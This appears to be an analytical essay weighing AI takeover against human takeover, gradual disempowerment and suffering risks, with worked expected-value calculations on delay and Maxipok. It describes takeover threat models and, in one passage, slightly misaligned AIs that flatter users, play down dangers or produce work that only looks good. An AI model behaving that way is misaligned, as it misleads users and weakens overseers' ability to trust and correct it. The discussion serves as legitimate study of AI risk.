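In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Evan Hubinger accepted Davidson's view if alignment is easy but rejected it if alignment is hard. Davidson asked whether the difficulty would affect how bad a takeover was, or only how likely. Hubinger answered that it would affect both. If alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and the chance of an AI takeover is 5 percent if it is easy and 45 percent if it is hard, then nine out of ten takeovers happen when alignment is hard. So even someone fairly optimistic about AIs in general should expect that an AI that takes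 over is probably one whose training in values went badly.

Another critic raised Karnofsky's point that good behavior in training reveals little about a capable AI's goals. A commenter compared Claude to an alien that was nice only because people would otherwise kill it. Someone asked for evidence that Claude would change if tricked into believing it controlled the world. The commenter conceded that Claude would probably stay nice, but said an AI able to rule the world would be a very different system.

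Several critics thought an AI takeover was much more likely to cause extinction than a human takeover, since few people want everyone else dead. One commenter was less sure, because past conquerors needed other people to fight and work for them, but a ruler with advanced AI would not. The commenter suggested that Hitler, given unlimited power, might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. Others replied that most human desires involve other people, even the desire to make everyone cower in fear. The first commenter thought AIs could satisfy those desires too, because developers could make them funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human.

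Humanity might recover from even a terrible dictatorship if people survive, which is a good reason to consider human takeover less bad than an AI takeover that kills everyone. But this reason is weaker than history suggests. Past dictators grew old and depended on guards who could turn against them, whereas advanced AI might give a dictator a very long life and guards who never disobey.

The ranking also depends on what happens far from the dictator. One commenter thought that even cruel people seldom have strong wishes about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well even if the dictator's surroundings were awful. Another replied that a selfish ruler would take those galaxies too and use their energy to live longer. The disagreement matters a great deal to a total utilitarian but hardly at all to someone who counts only people now alive.

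### Alignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, ask whether work to prevent takeover by AI makes takeover by people more likely. They consider an AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Such an AI may take over if it has the wrong goals. If it reliably does what its operators want, they may use it to take over themselves, which they could not do with an AI that ignores instructions. Making an AI follow human goals therefore prevents the first kind of takeover but makes the second possible.

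The conflict does not follow from the definition of alignment. An AI that serves one government might help it oppress everybody else, but one that gave proper weight to everyone's interests would refuse. However, somebody with enough access to the AI, whether an employee, a thief or a government that coerces the company, could use the methods that made it behave well to give it worse goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several leading methods probably worsen the tradeoff.

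- Representation engineering, the kind of method that made a badly trained Llama model more honest, can also make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power.
- Learning from feedback includes training on human ratings of a model's answers, and Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model gives the ratings. Both make AIs more helpful, including to people with bad aims. Developers also train AIs to refuse harmful requests, but users often find ways around this training, and a small amount of further training can remove it.
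- Corrigibility lets people correct an AI's mistakes. It also lets whoever gains control of the AI give it new goals.

They are more hopeful about research on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behavior stable when it meets strange or hostile inputs. This makes the AI harder to misuse without giving anyone a new way to choose its goals. They also see promise in AI control, or safeguards designed to work even if the AI tries to get around them. Outside risk assessments and less racing between developers could reduce both dangers. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, might reduce one danger while increasing the other. It would let more researchers study the model and keep any single group from monopolizing it, but anyone could retrain it for harmful purposes.

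Similarly, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI's tendency to protect its goals, which the standard argument treats as a danger, might also protect people from misuse. An AI that always keeps the values its makers gave it is less useful to a later tyrant than one that adopts whatever its controllers want next. But if the makers got the values wrong, or change their minds, they are stuck with a misaligned AI.

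They do not conclude that developers should give up on alignment, because the risk of misuse can lower its value without eliminating it. Suppose an unfriendly AI future is rated 0, a successful one 100, and a dictatorship −50. If obedient AI has an 80 percent chance of leading to success and a 20 percent chance of leading to dictatorship, the expected value of building it is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−50) = 70. Alignment would be no better than the unfriendly AI baseline if the chance of dictatorship were 50 percent and its rating −100.

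### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control even if nobody seized it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to function. Votes and strikes help, but this dependence matters more, and it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

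In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them get by working. If AIs can do nearly every job better and more cheaply, most of that money will stop going to workers. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to competitors that don't. People will also have less reason to learn skills that AI is about to replace, which will speed up the change.

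Culture has depended on people to carry it, so an ideology that destroyed the community that believed in it usually disappeared too. If AIs create and spread most ideas, and eventually form much of the audience, a harmful ideology could survive the ruin of its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily take on the same personality.

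Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. AI could put every government in that position by supplying tax revenue and replacing most officials. A government with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance could let it stop protests before they began.

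Using one institution to correct another can make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion. People can lose control even if no AI plots against them and each does what its user asks, as companies and governments hand over more decisions for fear of falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual AIs would not be enough.

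Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms the loss of control could take, one comfortable and one deadly. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today, but nearly all economic activity would serve purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AIs would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources to its own ends.

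The comfortable version resembles the permanent disempowerment that Nesov expects, and whether it is much better than the baseline again depends on one's moral views. Competition would determine what filled the rest of the universe, and the result could be worse than paperclips if unhappy minds worked harder. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites Bostrom's suggestion that anxious minds might be the most productive.

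### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this mechanism but argues that, unless AIs are misaligned, it would concentrate power among a few people without disempowering everyone. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earned wages, competition from new copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies could ask honest AIs where events were heading. Only a few dozen people would need to agree on a response, and they would have more time than in a sudden takeover. The essay guesses that disempowerment of everyone despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

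A reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more detail about how people would lose their influence, including how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. The reader also asked why, if everyone were starving while gold statues were built for AI gods, a politician wouldn't win an election by objecting.

One of the paper's authors gives a partial reply in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, people might still fail to solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. For example, AI diplomats for several small states in an arms race might negotiate peace, or they might race to make binding threats before the others could. A weaker state might refuse any compromise that it expected to leave it powerless later. The author is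 uncertain and thinks the answer depends on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite an argument that owning capital is not enough to stay in power when technology changes quickly. English landowners were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs. This gives any particular owner good reason to worry, but it is weaker evidence that humans as a whole would lose out, because the entrepreneurs were human. AIs could take the place of human owners only if the law let them keep property, or if they managed people's property without really serving the owners' interests. An AI that managed property that way would be misaligned, though perhaps only slightly.

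*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers a more persuasive version of gradual loss of control, in which AIs are slightly misaligned. About 20 companies in several rival blocs sell AIs that flatter their users and play down long-term dangers, because such AIs are popular. People who use them get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. More cautious people use AI less, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. None of the AIs wants to rule the world, but more and more resources go to things that nobody would value on reflection. According to the essay, alignment would probably not stay at this middling level for long. People could assign millions of AIs to improve it, and they would probably succeed unless those AIs settled for work that only looked good.

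If the objection is right, gradual loss of control would end in something like a human takeover, but with different sorts of people in charge. Davidson expects a dictator to be unusually bad because most decent people would not seize power. Shareholders and officials, by contrast, could end up controlling everything just by keeping what they had. They might be no worse than the average person, which would be a reason to rank this future above a deliberate takeover, though everyone else would still have to rely on their goodwill.

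### Near misses

In the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader suggested that if developers narrowly failed to align an AI, it would probably keep some human values, and its rule would be less bad. Writers who focus on preventing suffering are less confident, because an AI with almost human values might create an enormous number of conscious beings. If it were wrong about how to treat them, the result could be worse than under an AI that maximizes paperclips, which would have no reason to create conscious beings for their own sake.

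Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. They compare such futures to illnesses that many patients consider worse than death. By this comparison, a civilization can face outcomes worse than extinction. A small proportion of unhappy lives would be enough to meet the definition. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds lived in misery, that would be 10¹⁶ miserable minds, over a million times the number of people alive today.

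Whether this makes a future worse than an empty universe depends on how much weight suffering gets. Suppose 99 percent of lives are happy, 1 percent are miserable, and each miserable life counts w times as much as a happy one. The value per 100 lives is

99 − w

A classical utilitarian who sets w at 1 gets 98 and considers this future very good. Someone who sets w at 100 gets −1 and would prefer a universe full of paperclips. Sotala and Gloor describe several common beliefs that lead people toward the second view. Some people think it matters more to help those who exist than to create new happy beings. Others believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, in which case no finite w is high enough.

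An AI with values close to human ones could still cause suffering in several ways. If it misunderstood happiness, it might fill space with minds it wrongly believed to be happy. It might look after humans and sufficiently humanlike minds but ignore other minds, such as conscious characters in a computer game who exist only for players to kill. It might faithfully serve someone who enjoyed cruelty. Because it cared about others, its enemies could also extort it by threatening to create suffering, which wouldn't work on an AI that cared only about paperclips.

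Even a correctly built AI could cause suffering if its makers chose a goal that allowed it. Sotala and Gloor give the example of a superintelligence with roughly classical utilitarian goals. Bostrom has estimated that every second of delay in colonizing space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this estimate literally might build robots that suffered if designing painless ones would take longer. Its makers might regard the result as a success, but people who gave more weight to suffering would not.

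### Suffering under an indifferent AI

The case for preferring an indifferent AI assumes that it would cause little suffering itself, which is far from certain. Sotala and Gloor, like the reader of Barnett's essay who worried about frightened workers, think a superintelligence might build robots or software agents that suffer, which they call "suffering subroutines", since pain probably evolved in animals as an effective way to guide behavior. The workers might not even have happiness to balance the pain. On one theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escaping from danger, while positive ones encourage play and exploration that build up skills and resources. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have little reason to give them positive emotions.

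An indifferent AI might also run simulations detailed enough to contain conscious beings. It could simulate people to study human psychology, or repeat the history of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligent species evolve. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". Even a slight gain in knowledge or efficiency would justify this mistreatment to an AI that did not care about suffering, whereas an AI with some compassion would accept slower robots or less detailed simulations to avoid it.

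The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes "incidental" suffering, which is a side effect of pursuing another goal, from "agential" suffering, which somebody causes on purpose. The suffering of an indifferent AI's workers would be incidental. A sadistic dictator, or an enemy trying to extort a compassionate AI, would cause agential suffering and could design minds to suffer as intensely as possible. This is the main reason to fear that the worst human takeovers and near misses would be far worse than the baseline. Soares gives misaligned AI almost no chance of producing a future worse than an empty universe, but that estimate looks too low to anyone who takes suffering subroutines seriously.

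Someone who wants to minimize suffering therefore has to compare a fairly common harm with a rarer but more extreme one. Suppose an indifferent AI causes 1 unit of suffering on average. A near miss usually causes only half a unit, because the AI has some compassion, but occasionally it goes terribly wrong and causes 1,000 units. If this happens in 1 percent of near misses, their average is

0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 10.5

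which makes them about ten times as bad as indifference, even though 99 percent of them are better. If it happens in only one near miss in 10,000, the average is about 0.6 and a near miss is preferable. The break-even point is about one in 2,000.

Whether near misses are worse than an indifferent AI depends partly on what kinds of minds can suffer, which nobody knows. If only minds with a complicated sense of self can suffer, an indifferent AI might create few suffering workers, and near misses would look worse. If much simpler systems can suffer, such an AI might create vast numbers of them, and even imperfect compassion would be valuable. Sotala and Gloor also discuss an argument by Carl Shulman that favors near misses for people who weigh happiness and suffering equally. He argues that a civilization with even a weak preference for happiness would probably create more intense pleasure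 than intense pain, and that the balance between them could outweigh everything else. This gives people who weigh suffering much more heavily little reason to favor near misses, because a future with more happiness than misery could still contain an astronomical amount of misery.

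## Using the baseline in decisions

Choosing between actions requires probabilities as well as a ranking of futures. Nick Bostrom proposed a shortcut, Maxipok, that makes most of the ranking unnecessary. The rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

### Bostrom's rule and its assumption

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) traces the rule to Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for total utilitarians, because a catastrophe would destroy nearly all the value of the future, while faster progress would only bring that value forward a little.

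Someone who follows the rule compares policies only by their chances of catastrophe. Suppose one AI policy has a 70 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and another has a 60 percent chance. Someone following the rule would choose the first. But if success would be worth 50 under the first policy and 100 under the second, the expected values are 35 and 60, so the second policy is better. The rule is reliable only if successful futures are about equally good whatever people do now.

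Bostrom was aware of this, and wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption "Dichotomy". In their version, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero value and the other at some high value, and no action can move an outcome outside these clusters.

Ryan Greenblatt's guess that unaligned AIs might capture 10 to 30 percent of the value would put the unfriendly AI future between the low and high clusters, rather than in the low cluster where it is supposed to belong.

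### Two ways an action can help

MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

- ΔEV is the amount by which action x raises expected value, compared with a baseline action b.
- Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes action x.
- Kx is the expected value of the future if someone takes action x and no catastrophe occurs.
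- Pb and Kb are the same two quantities for the baseline action.

The baseline here is the action of wasting the time or money that x would have used. The unfriendly AI future is an outcome, and it appears in the formula only as one of the possible catastrophes. Pb is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if one decision-maker does nothing useful and everyone else carries on. Someone who confuses the baseline with the unfriendly AI future might take Pb to be the chance if nobody works on safety.

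The term (Px − Pb)Kb is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The term Px(Kx − Kb) is its "trajectory impact", which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe occurs. Under maxipok, only existential impact counts.

MacAskill and Assadi describe a choice in which this leads to a mistake. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to 0, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce diversity, which would make civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. They say that the world government is the worse option but don't work out the total. If Kb is 1, their figures give

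ΔEV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

By the same arithmetic, the world government would be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 percent.

Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so one invented case can't refute it. It could still be the best simple rule if people rarely face choices like this one. How often they do depends on whether futures fall into two clusters.

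### Whether futures fall into two clusters

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. If so, a society good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might eventually achieve 90 percent. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind.

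A more careful version of this defense is that people run out of things they want for themselves but can always spend more on doing good. In an extremely rich future, even people with a weak wish to do good might therefore spend nearly everything on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires have no such limit. A person might want to live as long as possible or collect star systems. People who act on principle may also have the wrong principles and, for example, fill space with temples to their god.

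Another defense is that there might be a limit to how good a future can be, and any pleasant future might come close to it. If a hundred billion people were free, happy and at peace on an unspoiled Earth, few people would give that up for a 0.1 percent chance of something better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. But the limit would have to be in a narrow range, low enough that most surviving civilizations come close to it and high enough that the present world hasn't.

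Badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since ten times as many beings in torment seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach. If a paradise around one star is nearly as good as a future can be, even a tiny chance that someone fills all those systems with misery would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who accepted this view would have no reason to follow Maxipok.

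One use of resources might also be so much better than all others that only a future devoted to it has much value. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best good "valorium". To test the idea, they ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Most people would at least hesitate, which suggests that the best possible experience is not over a thousand times better than the best that people have now, though people may be unable to imagine it. MacAskill and Assadi don't take a side.

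Their best argument against the two clusters holds even if valorium exists. Different groups may settle different parts of space, and a group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against much stronger attackers. The group that wants valorium might end up with 5 or 60 percent of the stars, and the value of the future would vary accordingly. A modest increase in that group's share would make the future much better without preventing any catastrophe.

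They also argue that someone who gives some weight to both the two-cluster picture and a more even spread should expect a mixture of the two, which puts some probability in the middle. They concede that this is too quick if much more is at stake when the two-cluster picture is true, because that picture would then dominate the average. But the same reasoning would give even more weight to ever more extreme theories, until the expected value of the best futures had no finite limit.

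A defender of Maxipok could give up Dichotomy and claim instead that the effects of anything short of catastrophe will disappear over millions of years. MacAskill and Assadi think this is probably wrong, because advanced AI could make institutions permanent. A government could give an AI the job of enforcing a constitution, store copies of the AI in many places, and regularly compare the working version with the original. They think some permanent arrangement of this kind is at least as likely as extinction this century.

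Together, these arguments make strict Dichotomy hard to believe. Maxipok could still be a good rule for unfriendly AI in particular, if preventing it does far more good than any available way of improving futures in which people keep control. Whether it does depends partly on how bad the unfriendly AI future is.

### When the catastrophe is worth something

The formula treats every catastrophe as worth zero. If a catastrophe has value V instead, the expected value of action x is PxKx + (1 − Px)V, and the expected value of the baseline action is PbKb + (1 − Pb)V. Subtracting the second from the first gives

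ΔEV = (Px − Pb)(Kb − V) + Px(Kx − Kb)

This extension follows directly from the definitions, although *Beyond Existential Risk* does not include it. Preventing a catastrophe is worth only the difference in value between the future without it and the future with it. Prevention is therefore less valuable if V is positive, perhaps because the AI creates happy minds, and more valuable if V is negative, perhaps because the AI's workers suffer.

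An action may also change V. If it raises the value of a catastrophe from V to Vx, it adds a further

(1 − Px)(Vx − V)

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover, a future under human control is worth 1, and a takeover is worth 0. Training that made a misaligned AI kinder, so that its rule was worth 0.1, would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected value of the future. Reducing the chance of a takeover by 2 percentage points would add the same amount. Someone who followed Maxipok would ignore the benefit of the training, since a takeover worth 0.1 would still be a catastrophe.

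### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses simple figures to argue that people who care about the long term should pay more attention to the quality of the futures in which humanity survives. He defines "Surviving" as the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" as the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. He measures value as a share of the best future people could feasibly achieve.

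His illustrative figures are 0.8 for Surviving and 0.1 for Flourishing, which he describes as close to his own views. Ending all risk of catastrophe would raise Surviving from 0.8 to 1, for a gain of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as ending all risk of catastrophe.

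| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from ending catastrophe | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

MacAskill gives all three ratios. The gains in the lower two rows come from applying his method to his figures.

He treats both human extinction and takeover by misaligned AI as worth roughly zero. Suppose instead that every catastrophe is an AI takeover, and that the AI's future is worth 15 percent as much as the future humans would have had. MacAskill does not make this calculation, but on his scale V is then 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015, and the gain from ending catastrophe falls from 0.02 to

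0.2 × (0.1 − 0.015) = 0.017

Giving the unfriendly AI future some value therefore makes little difference here. But someone who misread "15 percent" as a share of the best feasible future would set V at 0.15, which is higher than Flourishing. Preventing a takeover would then appear to do harm, since 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.15) = −0.01. That answer would be correct if unaligned AIs really would achieve 15 percent of the best feasible future and humans only 10 percent. Anyone who borrows a figure such as Greenblatt's 10 to 30 percent therefore needs to check what it is a percentage of.

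The ratio of 36 compares solving one problem completely with solving the other completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his position, because it is less clear how to improve Flourishing. On his figures, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one of Surviving. But if the same money could either reduce the risk of catastrophe by 1 point or improve Flourishing by a tenth of a point, reducing the risk would add slightly more value (0.001 against 0.0008).

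MacAskill also notes that a world that narrowly avoids catastrophe is probably less well coordinated than average, so its future may be worse than average. If the futures that safety work saves are worth 0.05 rather than 0.1, preventing every catastrophe would add only 0.01.

### Why takeover is a different case from extinction

Many people who doubt that anyone can predictably improve the distant future make an exception for preventing extinction. They assume that some civilization is better than none, so they don't need to predict what that civilization will be like. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that this reasoning does not apply to preventing AI takeover.

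After a takeover, AIs would probably build a large civilization of their own, so preventing a takeover is good for the long term only if that civilization would be worse than the human one. MacAskill suspects that most readers think it would be. But that is a judgment about the quality of a civilization, like judging that the distant future would go better if one country rather than another became dominant. Someone who thinks such judgments are hopeless can't use the exception for extinction to justify work on AI alignment. They could still justify it by the harm a takeover would do to people alive today.

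Preventing extinction itself looks less valuable once we account for other civilizations that might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. The chance that neither would happen is about 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. If the replacements would be as good as humans on average, preventing extinction is worth about 75 percent less than it would be if nothing could replace us.

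In the formula, this makes V equal to 0.75 when Kb is 1. The world government that prevented bioterrorism would then gain only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 from preventing extinction, and its overall effect would be −0.0475 instead of −0.04.

An AI takeover would probably leave no room for these replacements, so in that case V depends on the AI's own civilization.

### Deciding whether to wait

Matthew Barnett gave rough ratings to four futures: 100 for aligned AI now, 50 for aligned AI in 100 years, 15 for unaligned AI now, and 25 for unaligned AI in 100 years. These are enough for a worked example, but Barnett did not combine them with probabilities, so the calculations that follow are not his.

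If the chance of alignment is even, building AI now scores

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 15 = 57.5

Waiting 100 years to be certain of alignment scores 50, so building now is better. If the chance of alignment now is p, building now scores 15 + 85p, so waiting is better when p is below 35/85, or about 41 percent.

Few people propose waiting a century. If the ratings change evenly over the 100 years, aligned AI is worth 95 after ten years and unaligned AI is worth 16. Someone who starts with an even chance of alignment should then wait ten years if the delay would raise that chance to at least about 53 percent. The ratings therefore support a ten-year delay if safety research makes even modest progress, although they count against waiting a century.

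Unlike Barnett, a total utilitarian would see almost no loss from delay, because the universe will last for billions of years. If delay loses no value and unaligned AI is worth 0, building now scores 100p and waiting scores 100r, where r is the chance of alignment after the delay. Waiting is then better whenever r exceeds p, even slightly, so Bostrom's rule works perfectly in this case.

If delay does lose something, whether to wait also depends on the value of the unfriendly AI future. Suppose delay lowers the value of aligned AI from 100 to 99 and leaves the value of unfriendly AI unchanged. If unfriendly AI is worth 0, someone who starts with an even chance of alignment should wait if doing so raises that chance by just over half a percentage point. If unfriendly AI is worth 90, they should wait only if the chance rises by more than 5.5 points, because they have less to gain from alignment.

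Barnett makes a similar point in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* (2025). An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing of value behind, so preventing it would be worth a long delay in other progress. An AI takeover, however, might leave something of value. Barnett therefore suspects that people who favor delaying AI usually care about the human species for its own sake, even when they present their case as utilitarian.

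In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett had already judged delay by each of his three moral views. He thought its value was unclear for total utilitarians and positive for people who want to preserve the species. He thought delay was probably harmful on the view that counts only people now alive or soon to be born, if AI posed less than a 1-in-3 risk of extinction or something similarly bad.

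### Counting the deaths of people now alive

In the comments on his 2025 essay, Barnett works out what a pause would mean for people now alive. He supposes that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent and that a ten-year pause would cut it to 1 percent. About 68 million people would die in each of those years. If advanced AI could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3 percent of the world's population, in order to lower everyone's risk by one percentage point.

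The commenter he was answering accepted that a pause is a bad deal if it reduces the risk by less than about 1 percentage point a year and future lives are given no weight. But the commenter expected a bigger reduction and also cared about humanity's survival.

Bostrom (2026) considers the same question in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't a safe baseline. The paper counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves out aliens, digital minds and other speculative matters.

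In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of that, building it immediately increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or if x is below about 97 percent. The result depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If success extended life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the same inequality gives a limit of about 33 percent.

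The 97 percent figure applies only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. When people can wait, Bostrom finds that the best delay depends on the initial risk and how quickly safety research reduces it. If the risk is low, people should usually build superintelligence at once. If it is higher, they should usually wait, though seldom for ten years or more. The longest delays are best when safety progress is fairly slow, since very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes the gain from waiting too small. If the risk is extreme and research hardly reduces it, people should never build superintelligence.

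A rough calculation shows why a higher risk of disaster justifies a longer wait. In Bostrom's model, a person with 40 years left has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in any given year, so waiting a year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about 2.5 percent of its current level. If the risk of disaster is 20 percent, the chance of success has to rise from 80 to 82 percent. If the risk is 80 percent, the chance of success has to rise only from 20 to 20.5 percent.

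Assuming a constant risk of death makes short delays look worse than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, less than the assumed 2.5 percent, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, someone facing a 20 percent risk of disaster should wait a year if doing so lowers the risk by as little as about 0.6 percentage points.

Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, so Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less than the one before. Such people should accept less risk and usually wait longer. In his model, old, sick and poor people have more reason to hurry than young and comfortable ones, and it could make sense to wait much longer if other medical advances were about to slow aging.

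He also distinguishes the period before anyone can build advanced AI from a pause between building it and using it widely. Researchers would probably learn about safety fastest once they had the actual system to test, so a pause at that point could be especially useful. In many versions of the model, the best pause lasts a few months or years. In some, developers should speed up beforehand to reach that stage sooner. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous the system is, developers should set the launch date based on the results, waiting longer if the system keeps failing.

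Bostrom's 2003 argument could justify a very long delay for a small reduction in risk, but his 2026 models rarely do. The main difference is whose interests count. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned to include an analysis based on reducing existential risk but left it out because of length. A reply in the LessWrong discussion suggests treating concern for existing people as one part of a more complicated moral view. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favor of rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

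Economists can reach the opposite conclusion with a different assumption about well-being. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take as their baseline a best case in which a perfectly aligned AI makes humanity enormously rich, which is close to the opposite of the unfriendly AI future. They ask what a planner acting for humanity would give up to avoid various disasters. If the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero, the planner would often prefer never to build the AI. The planner changes this decision only if extra wealth can keep raising well-being without limit. Bostrom's simplest model gives a different answer because its main benefit is longer life, and he counts every additional year equally.

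### Common errors

One common mistake is to treat the default outcome as certain. Suppose someone rates a world dictatorship at 10 and unfriendly AI at 0, and concludes that people should accept a dictator who promises to prevent unfriendly AI. This would follow if unfriendly AI were the only alternative. But if refusing the dictator leaves a 60 percent chance of success, rated at 100, and a 40 percent chance of unfriendly AI, then refusing has an expected value of 60, far better than the dictatorship's 10. Accepting the dictator makes sense only if the chance of success is below 10 percent.

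Treating the baseline's zero as a measurement is also a mistake. A person who sets unfriendly AI at 0 for convenience can compare gambles, but can't say that one future is twice as good as another. MacAskill's ratio of 36 is meaningful only because he thinks catastrophes really are worth about nothing. If the average catastrophe contained enough suffering to be worth −0.1 on his scale, preventing catastrophe would gain 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.04, and the ratio would be 18. People are especially likely to make this mistake when they combine numbers from two writers, one of whom uses zero for an empty universe and the other for whatever an unfriendly AI would do.

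A less obvious error is to take the value of one future from one moral view and the value of another future from a different view. Suppose that waiting ten years would raise the chance of alignment from 80 to 90 percent. Someone who counts only people alive now might say that the delay reduces the value of success from 100 to 92, because about 8 percent of them would die during the wait, and that an AI takeover would be worth 0. A total utilitarian might say that the delay loses nothing, and that a takeover would be worth 50 because the AIs would be happy. It would be an error to combine the first view's loss from delay with the second view's value for a takeover.

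| Values used | Build now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only people now alive | 80 | 82.8 |
| Counting all well-being | 90 | 95 |
| Careless mixture | 90 | 87.8 |

With these invented numbers, both moral views favor waiting, but the mixture favors building now because it counts the deaths from delay and leaves out the deaths from a takeover. Someone who is unsure which view is right should score both options completely under each view before combining the results. With equal weight on each view and scores on a common scale, building now gets 85 and waiting gets 88.9.
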